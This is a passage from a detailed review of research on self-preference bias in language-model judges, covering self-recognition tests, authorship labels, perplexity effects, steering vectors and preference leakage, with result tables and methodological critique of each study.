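| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 points | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 2.1 | 13.5 |

The last column deals with the Sydney problem. If both answers say "Sydney", the judge can't prefer its own just because it agrees with the conclusion. All three judges still favored their own version, so something in the reasoning or wording made a difference. The cause could be recognition, better writing, or a preference for familiar text, none of which this control removes. The results in the middle column are less clear because the margins of error are wide, and the excess for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B can't be distinguished from zero.

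Open-ended tasks add another problem, because models decide which answer lost. The three gold judges agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they wrongly mark the tested judge's own answer as the loser, that judge's correct vote for it counts as unearned credit.

The results may not carry over to newer judges or other formats. Most of the judges were released in 2024 or earlier, and all the tests used pairwise choices, the format in which Pombal and colleagues found self-preference to be strongest. Their results for GPT-5 judging its own faulty code suggest that, in at least one newer model, more favoritism remains after accounting for ordinary mistakes, though they grouped answers by difficulty and did not match them question by question.

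### Reasoning before the verdict

In earlier tests, judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their control. The table gives the excess, in points, without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
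| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The excess fell in 11 of the 15 cases, but on mathematics it rose for three of the five judges, sharply for two of them. On MMLU, the raw figures rose for four of the five judges, which Roytburg and colleagues describe as a rise in self-preference, but the excess fell for all five. With reasoning, these judges became less accurate on the questions they had failed but also more even-handed, because they chose their own wrong answers more often and their rate of choosing other models' wrong answers rose by more.

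The comparison is rough because the two runs cover different numbers of items. On MMLU, each of these judges had 58 to 145 lost items without reasoning and 591 to 887 with it. The large benefit reported earlier for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 didn't reappear either, as its raw figure fell only from 49.7% to 46.6%.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 general requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and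 they scored 9.25 and 9.375.

Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, the model judged equal pairs written by two other models, one of which they had designated as the target.

bias = share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times − share in which it picks the target both times

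LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. This was the highest bias of the 20 models, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 22.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points. It picked its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to zero.

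A score near zero can also come from poor judging. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.1 because it almost never chose the same answer after the order of the two answers was swapped. To catch such cases, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B identified the better answer 51% of the time, and seven of the 20 models got less than 80% right. Of the other 13, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8, and three fell in between. The researchers found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

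Subtracting the baseline corrects for position bias, but it's hard to see how it could also remove a judge's general preferences for style and length, as Yang and colleagues argue it does. The choice of target is arbitrary, so the answer that suits those preferences will be the target only about half the time. The baseline is therefore roughly half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict when the order of the answers changes. After the subtraction, a judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them would still seem to favor itself.

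The pairs may not be equal either. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable because the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases. Still, if the two models consistently score some styles differently than the judge does, the judge could appear biased in either direction. For example, if GPT-5 and Gemini score Claude's style higher than Claude does, they will pair its answers with answers that Claude scores higher, and Claude will appear biased against itself.

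The bias also depends on the task. Llama-3.3-70B had one of the largest excesses in the stand-in test when it judged factual questions, but its bias was −15.1 points on these general requests. It may repeat its factual mistakes when it judges, yet prefer the way other models write.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the models that favored themselves by having the judge compare the two answers on each of the five criteria before choosing a winner. The bias fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average reduction in the other three must have been less than 20%. The published prompt tells the judge to output only a final letter, so it never writes down the five comparisons. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse, in line with the mixed results of Roytburg and colleagues.

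### Judging choices instead of writing

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by giving the judges nothing that a model had written. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

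Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings than they gave the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, whose ratings fell on two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time.

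The result depends heavily on leaving out those two judges. A second analysis, which kept all ten and let the size of the bias vary by judge, also found no significant self-preference on average. But the judges differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion. Some may therefore favor themselves while others do the opposite, leaving an average near zero, as in the equal-quality test. The judges also saw only lists of ready-made sentences, so they may still favor their own prose.

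## Does recognizing its own text make a judge prefer it?

Some judges, such as Qwen2.5-72B, favor their own wrong answers over equally wrong answers from other models. One proposed cause is self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own outputs from other text. This would explain the bias only if judges recognize their own text and their verdicts depend on who they take the author to be, even in ordinary judging, when the prompt doesn't mention authorship. There is good evidence that judges respond to authorship when a prompt or extra training points it out. The evidence that they recognize their own text is mixed, and there is little evidence that recognition drives ordinary verdicts.

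### The news-summary experiments

The hypothesis comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, with a human-written summary of each article, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarize the same articles. Each model then saw its own summary paired with one by another model or a person. In one test it was asked to pick the better summary, and in a separate test, the one it had written. The researchers turned the probabilities of the two possible replies into a confidence score and averaged it over both orders of the summaries.

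GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did less well, and Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. All three models also preferred their own summaries, too strongly for all of them to be right. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.6 against GPT-4's, the scores would add up to 1.3, but the scores of two judges with the same standards would add up to 1.

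To test whether recognition affects preference, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well models recognize their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify the author of summaries of 500 articles, then tested them on summaries of the other 500. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with it. The study used two news collections, and training on one had the same effect on the other.

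Fine-tuning could have changed the models in some other way, so the researchers trained further versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They also trained one version to always answer "1" and another to answer at random. The recognition and preference scores of all these models fell on the same line, so the relationship doesn't depend on training a model to identify authors. But confidence could still be a common cause of both scores. Fine-tuning on authorship made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, and both scores are averages of confidence. If a model already favors its own summary on both questions, greater confidence alone would raise both scores.

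The results for individual pairs are less consistent. On XSum, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary correlated at 0.41 with its preference for that summary before fine-tuning, and at 0.74 after fine-tuning on 500 XSum articles. For Llama 2, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

Panickssery and colleagues also tested for reverse causation. If fine-tuning had made a model write better summaries, it might recognize them by their quality, and its preference for them would be justified. The researchers had judges compare summaries from the fine-tuned and original models. Those from the fine-tuned models received an average preference of only 0.46, and they scored above 0.51 in just 22% of the combinations of judge and dataset, so better writing doesn't explain the result. However, this test can't detect whether a judge answers the authorship question by picking the summary it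 likes more.

In a final experiment, the researchers labeled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each switched to preferring the summary labeled as its own, even though it hadn't written that summary. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence, not proof. They could rule out particular alternatives but not every one, and they thought full confirmation would require tools for tracing cause and effect inside a model. Some alternatives are hard to separate from the hypothesis. If a model recognizes its text because it is wordy, a link between wordiness and preference is part of how recognition works, so it doesn't count against the hypothesis. The experiments compare models with more or less ability to recognize themselves, which doesn't show that a judge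 prefers a particular summary because it has recognized it. The researchers also had no independent measure of quality, and the excess on these summaries was negative when Roytburg and colleagues later compared them with matched stand-ins.

### How well models recognize their own text

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) reports much weaker self-recognition, using a test based on the security questions banks use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them recognize themselves, such as a request to invent an entity with three unique powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

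No model that Davidson and colleagues tested could consistently recognize its own answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only 30% of the time, well below the roughly 50% expected of a model that can't recognize itself. Weaker models usually picked stronger models' answers as their own, and the order of preference resembled public rankings of the models' ability. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the answer they considered best.

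Some of the successes came from obvious habits, though these weren't the only clue. Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often said that, as an AI, it couldn't do the task, and then did it anyway. With answers of up to 100 words, Claude's accuracy was 82% when the answer had such an opening and 62% when it had neither such an opening nor a refusal.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, and found even less self-recognition. The models wrote 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500 words. When each model tried to name the author from a list of all ten, accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Some models' reasoning linked good writing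 with GPT and Claude. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a Gemini text to Claude because the text used the pattern "not merely X but Y".

Bai and colleagues argue that self-recognition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of self-preference. However, their test may understate how well models recognize their own text. When asked whether they had written a text, several models almost always said no, and GPT-5's reasoning included the statement that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Panickssery and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-4 when it judged one summary at a time. It rarely claimed to have written any summary, but it was more confident of having written its own summaries than those by others. A model's yes-or-no answers can therefore fail to show some of its ability to recognize its own text.

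Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models generally recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. Results also varied by subject and by whether the text appeared in a user's message or as the model's own earlier reply.

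In the pairwise tests, models that claimed their own text more often also tended to rate it higher more often. Differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition scores, depending on the type of text. St. Amand and colleagues also compared recognition with the models' ratings from people's votes on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. In the standard pairwise test, each 100-point lead in Arena rating over the other model raised recognition accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Strong models therefore seem good at recognizing their own text partly because they are usually compared with weaker models.

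To remove this advantage, the researchers estimated each model's accuracy against an opponent with the same rating.

| Model | Estimated accuracy, two texts | Estimated accuracy, one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
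| Average | 59.9% | 54.0% |

In the two-text test, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, and for 17 of them the margin of error excluded 50%. Some models therefore appear to recognize their own text even when people rate the two models about equally. But a judge that likes its own style more than people do would also score above 50% if it claimed whichever text it preferred. In that case, preference would produce the apparent recognition, whereas the original hypothesis was that recognition produces preference.

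### Changing what the judge takes to be its own

Labels avoid this problem because the judge doesn't have to recognize anything. Chae and colleagues followed their blind test of story elements with a labeled one. For each of the ten judges, they formed 40 pairs, matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that it had rated almost the same without knowing the source. The judge then rated each selection six times, three times labeled as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model". The labels didn't name any model because, in an earlier experiment, the name "Claude" had raised scores and "Gemini" had lowered them.

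| Who made the selection | Average rating when labeled as the judge's own | Average rating when labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by about 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their blind ratings, six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

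The effect was smaller and less uniform for research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a shared style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

These experiments show that judges can act on authorship information when they have it, but not that they identify authorship without being given it. In the blind version of the story test, which used the same judges and selections, the judges showed no reliable self-preference on average. Chae and colleagues suggest that the selections contained too few clues for the judges to recognize their own.

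Real names can have a different effect. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly. This may be because some models don't know their own names. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist, presumably because its training data predated its release. The phrase "your own selection" doesn't require a model to know its name. The models' reputations may also have influenced the judges.

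St. Amand and colleagues instead fine-tuned three small models to identify their own text, then had them rank answers to 805 general requests. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower than before in five of seven training conditions.

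The researchers then trained models to identify another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to claim Qwen's answers, ranked them 1.14 places higher afterward. Qwen, trained to claim the answers of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked them 0.33 places higher. This is probably the best evidence that training a judge to claim a text can change its verdict. A general improvement in telling styles apart would not explain why each judge's preference shifted toward the model whose text it had learned to claim.

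However, another possible and simpler explanation is that training a model to answer "this one" whenever it sees Qwen's style may have taught it to choose that style when asked similar questions, including questions about quality. Consistent with this, the largest shifts came from the training format closest to the judging task. Training a model to pick the same texts for a reason unrelated to authorship would help separate the two explanations. Even if authorship explains the shifts, these models were trained to behave this way, and an ordinary judge may not.

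### Disguising the author

If recognition causes self-preference in ordinary judging, hiding clues to authorship should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Models chose an answer and gave a short reason. Judges then compared pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and the researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

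The five main judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, its tendency to claim the answer as its own correlated at 0.63 with its tendency to prefer it. Mahbub and Feng then had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and recognition also fell, especially in the stronger models. The table shows the results for four more judges.

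| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, original → synonyms | Identified its own answer, original → synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% → 66.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% → 67.8% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% → 68.6% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% → 36.1% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The researchers also tested whether swapping in synonyms simply made the answers worse. They had each judge compare answers that other models had written, with and without the synonyms. The swaps affected verdicts much less than when the judge had written the altered answer itself. Separately, 30 people made 2,500 comparisons of original and altered answers and showed no preference for either version. The judges were therefore responding to something specific to their own wording.

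It is less clear that the judges were responding to authorship. Mistral Small identified its own answer only 8.3% of the time, so it usually either claimed the other model's answer or changed its claim when the order changed. Yet it chose its own wrong answer 73.2% of the time, and its self-preference dropped the most of the four even though its recognition score barely changed. Recognition seems unlikely to cause such a strong preference in a judge that so rarely reports it, although the recognition scores cover a wider set of pairs than the preference scores. Small changes of wording also make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, which could explain the drop in self-preference instead.

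The synonyms also reduced some justified preferences, which can make a judge that is usually right less accurate. Across all pairs with one correct answer, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points and Llama 4 Maverick's by 1.1.

A similar test with computer programs found a larger but less reliable effect. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model rewrite a judge's faulty programs in a different coding style without changing their output. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, it chose the correct program 22.7% of the time before the rewriting and 54.6% afterward. These percentages fit 5 and 12 out of 22, so the sample was probably tiny. The model's recognition score on the same comparison went from 13.6% to 14.3%, so a drop in recognition can't explain the improvement.

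Another experiment removed more of the stylistic clues by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in its own style. Both recognition and harmful self-preference increased, although the bias should have almost disappeared if style were its only basis. The two answers still differed in what they claimed, and the judge chose the one that matched its own view. Mahbub and Feng call this match "shared belief". A judge can use it to guess which answer it wrote, but it can also prefer an answer it agrees with without knowing who wrote it.

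They then tested whether judges follow their original belief or their own writing style. They paired the judge's original wrong choice with the competitor's explanation, and the competitor's correct choice with an explanation by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct answer when it came with their own explanation, so their own writing could outweigh their original belief. The weaker models instead chose the competitor's explanation more often. However, stronger models may write more convincing explanations, and the researchers didn't control for persuasiveness, so either style or quality could account for the change.

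In the stricter test by Roytburg and colleagues, some judges preferred their own version even when the stand-in gave the same wrong answer, so a judge's belief that its answer is correct doesn't fully explain the preference either.

### Steering the judge from inside

Researchers can also push a model toward a certain behavior with activation steering. This method adds a fixed set of numbers (a steering vector) to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a vector that Ackerman and Panickssery found in Llama 3 8B. Adding it could make the model claim or deny authorship, including of texts it had not written. This suggests that the model represents authorship internally in a form researchers can manipulate, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it judges quality.

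In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector that would change the quality verdicts themselves. Llama 3.1 8B compared its summaries of 1,000 XSum articles with GPT-3.5's, and three gold judges decided which of its choices were justified. The researchers built vectors either by averaging the difference between activations for biased and unbiased verdicts or by adjusting a vector's numbers step by step until the verdict changed. The table shows how many of the judge's original verdicts each method reversed. An ideal method would score 100% in the first column and zero in the others.

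| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| DPO training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% figure overstates the benefit of steering, because the averaged vectors mostly made the judge vote against its own summary whether or not it was better. The adjusted vector without author labels also reversed about half of the justified choices. DPO corrected fewer unjustified choices but reversed far fewer justified ones. A prompt reminding the judge about self-preference corrected no unjustified choices.

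The vectors therefore don't separate favoritism from the judge's other reasons for liking a summary. They also don't show that recognition is involved, because the researchers built them from verdicts about quality. A more direct test would be to suppress the model's claims of authorship with a vector like Ackerman and Panickssery's and see whether its quality verdicts on unlabeled texts change while its accuracy on other models' texts stays the same.

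### When nobody mentions authorship

In ordinary judging, a model sees unlabeled text and has not been specially trained to recognize its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for self-preference under these conditions by reanalyzing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models each described the same products, research papers and films, then chose between each model's description and one written by a person. Because every model judged every model's text, Żatuchin could separate a description's appeal to all the judges from any extra preference by the model that wrote it.

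The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points on average, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 3 points or less. The shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

This is good evidence against strong favoritism in the five models tested, but they date from 2024 or earlier, and each choice was between a model's text and a person's. A judge that picks almost any model's text over a human's has little room to show an extra preference for its own. Comparing two models' texts directly might reveal such a preference.

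In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, the newer models favored their own answers without labels, but they favored answers from the same company's other model about as much. If this happened because judges recognized their own answers, they should have favored those answers more. The judges might recognize a style that the company's models share, or related models might have similar standards. Ansari and colleagues prefer to describe the bias without labels as an affinity for a model's own output, which doesn't require recognition.

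Żatuchin also analyzed an experiment in which four models answered questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by a model. The extra preference for a model's own passage was much larger, at 14.8 points. But a model's own passage usually contains the answer it would have given anyway, so the model may have favored the passage because it agreed with it, as in the paraphrasing experiment. Passages by related models received much of the same advantage, which again doesn't require the judge to recognize its own text.

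## Do judges favor text they find predictable?

Judges tend to find their own answers predictable, as measured by low perplexity, so a preference for predictable text would produce self-preference even in a judge that couldn't recognize its own answers. Such a judge would also favor other models' text when it was predictable. Several studies have found that judges' errors correlate with predictability, and judges clearly favor models related to them. Showing that predictability itself causes these patterns is much harder, because predictable text is often better.

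### Win rates at different levels of perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues tested the idea on the Chatbot Arena conversations they had used to measure bias. They calculated the judge's perplexity for both answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters picked answer A. Suppose that where A is much more predictable than B, people pick A 55% of the time and the judge picks it 75% of the time. The judge would be picking the more predictable answer 20 percentage points more often than people do.

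Four of the six open models tested (Vicuna-7b, Vicuna-13b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Stablelm showed no clear tendency. The paper's text includes dolly-v2-12b among the models that favored predictable answers, but a figure caption lists it as an exception. Versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which judged only other models' answers, also reacted to perplexity more than people did.

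The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. If authorship mattered, a judge would pick its own answer more often than an equally predictable answer by another model. For all but two of the six models, dolly and stablelm, the two sets of win rates were similar, so who had written the answer made little difference at a given level of predictability.

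GPT-4 had by far the highest bias in the same study, but its perplexities weren't available, so the experiment couldn't test whether predictability explains that bias. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead favor answers that follow its own policies, such as stating a caveat before answering.

The results for the other models don't fully fit the explanation either. On average, all six models' own answers were more predictable to them, and oasst-pythia-12b overrated predictable answers, yet its self-preference score was slightly below zero. Vicuna-7b's score was close to zero. A bias toward predictable text may therefore be too weak to produce much self-preference, or other biases may offset it.

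The data are also correlational. If long, tidy answers are more predictable, a judge that favors length and tidiness more than people do would produce the same curves without responding to perplexity.

### Correcting a judge for likelihood

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the bias and remove it. Their judges, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, scored sentences that people had already rated. Some sentences expressed database entries in English and others corrected a writer's grammar. The measure is

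bias = rank correlation between log P(text) and (judge's score − human score)

A positive value means that the judge overrates likely sentences and underrates unlikely ones. To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues gave the judge a prompt containing the eight training examples that showed it most strongly, with their human scores. For comparison, they used eight random examples. The table gives the results with the random examples first, then with the chosen ones.

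| Task | Judge | Bias | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entries | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.58 |
| Database entries | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Grammar | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.52 |
| Grammar | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.48 → 0.52 |

Bias fell and agreement with people rose in every row, though many of the changes weren't statistically significant. The chosen examples probably helped in other ways besides making the judges less likely to reward predictable text. When GPT-3.5 scored the fluency of the database sentences, its agreement with people rose from 0.41 to 0.55 even though its bias went up slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29.

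The measure has two problems. It uses the probability of the whole sentence without adjusting for length, so some of the bias could be a preference for short sentences. Ohi and colleagues also had to use Llama 2's probabilities for GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5's own weren't available. GPT-3.5 still had the larger bias, which suggests a preference for text to which language models in general assign a high probability, not specifically for text that GPT-3.5 would write.

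### Changing predictability and nothing else

A stronger test would vary a text's predictability without changing its quality. The most ambitious attempts concern retrievers, models that rank documents by relevance to a search query. Many retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common and so raises perplexity. Human annotators found few differences in quality between the versions, but the average relevance score from retrievers fell as average perplexity rose. For one retriever, the correlations were below −0.8 on three datasets.

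The researchers used a two-stage regression to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and positive but not significant in two.

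This method works only if machine authorship affects the score through perplexity alone. With two kinds of author, the estimate reduces to

effect = difference in average score / difference in average perplexity

If a retriever scores machine-written documents 0.2 higher and their perplexity is 10 points lower, the estimated effect of perplexity is −0.02 per point, even if the retriever was responding to vocabulary or length instead.

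Later work has weakened the case that judges favor text they find predictable. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human and machine versions of the same passages and counted how often a retriever gave the higher relevance score to the version that was more predictable to it. The rate was close to the 50% expected by chance and often lower, at 42.2% for a retriever called Contriever on scientific claims. Contriever initially scored human text higher, but the usual fine-tuning on search data reversed this.

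*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the reversal. In the search data, passages labeled relevant are more fluent than the rest, so a retriever can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. Perplexity alone explained very little, correlating with relevance scores at only −0.02 to −0.03 across about 57.6 million query-document pairs. This evidence comes from retrievers, but a judge could learn to favor fluent text from its training labels in the same way.

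Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, attempted the experiment for judges. They wanted pairs of short stories by one model, on the same prompt and of similar length and quality, that differed only in predictability. They tried three ways of getting the less predictable story from Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

- Asking Zephyr for an improbable story had no clear effect on predictability.
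- Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 roughly doubled the perplexity but damaged the stories. In one, a river on a map "hasn't existed for centuries", and a paragraph later someone has erased it. In a blind reading of four pairs, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence, and the others scored 2, 3, 4 and 4.
- Choosing ordinary stories that happened to differ gave a much smaller gap, and two of the four less predictable stories in the blind reading scored 1 and 2.

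The two researchers never showed the eight pairs of stories to a judge, because too many of the less predictable stories failed the quality standard they had set in advance. They read the pairs themselves and preferred the more predictable story in six, so a judge with the same preference might have been right about which stories were better.

Their main study did use judges, drawn from two model families at successive stages of training, and found at most a weak preference for predictable stories. With length held constant, the OLMo-2 judges favored the more predictable story by 2 or 3 percentage points on an average pair, and the Zephyr judges slightly favored the less predictable one. Most of these results can't be distinguished from zero. Training made the models' own stories clearly more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. However, each judge read only the other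 family's stories, and the more predictable story usually came from a later stage of training, so the study can't isolate the effect of predictability.

The synonym experiment by Mahbub and Feng comes closest to the missing test, since people saw no difference in quality after the swaps. But the swaps probably changed both predictability and the clues to authorship, so either change could explain the result.

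### Judges that favor their students

If judges favor familiar text, they should also favor text from models that write like them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created such models in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another.

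For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from both teachers. If each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures how far two judges disagree, so a preference that GPT-4o and Llama share would cancel out, and a score near zero doesn't mean that both judges are fair.

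The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini fell as the relationship between the judge and the source of the training data became more distant.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same company | 2.8% |

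Recognition doesn't seem to explain this, because the judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers. When they had to pick their own student's answer from two, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. A small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers, and the judges favored those traces.

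Some of the traces were stylistic. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, changing the wording lowered the score only from 18.8% to 18.2%. Paraphrasing also didn't help in a separate test that compared GPT-4's judgments with human votes on answers by models trained on GPT-4's outputs. The gap between GPT-4's errors in favor of those models and its errors against them rose slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of human-labeled examples cut the gap to 7.3 points.

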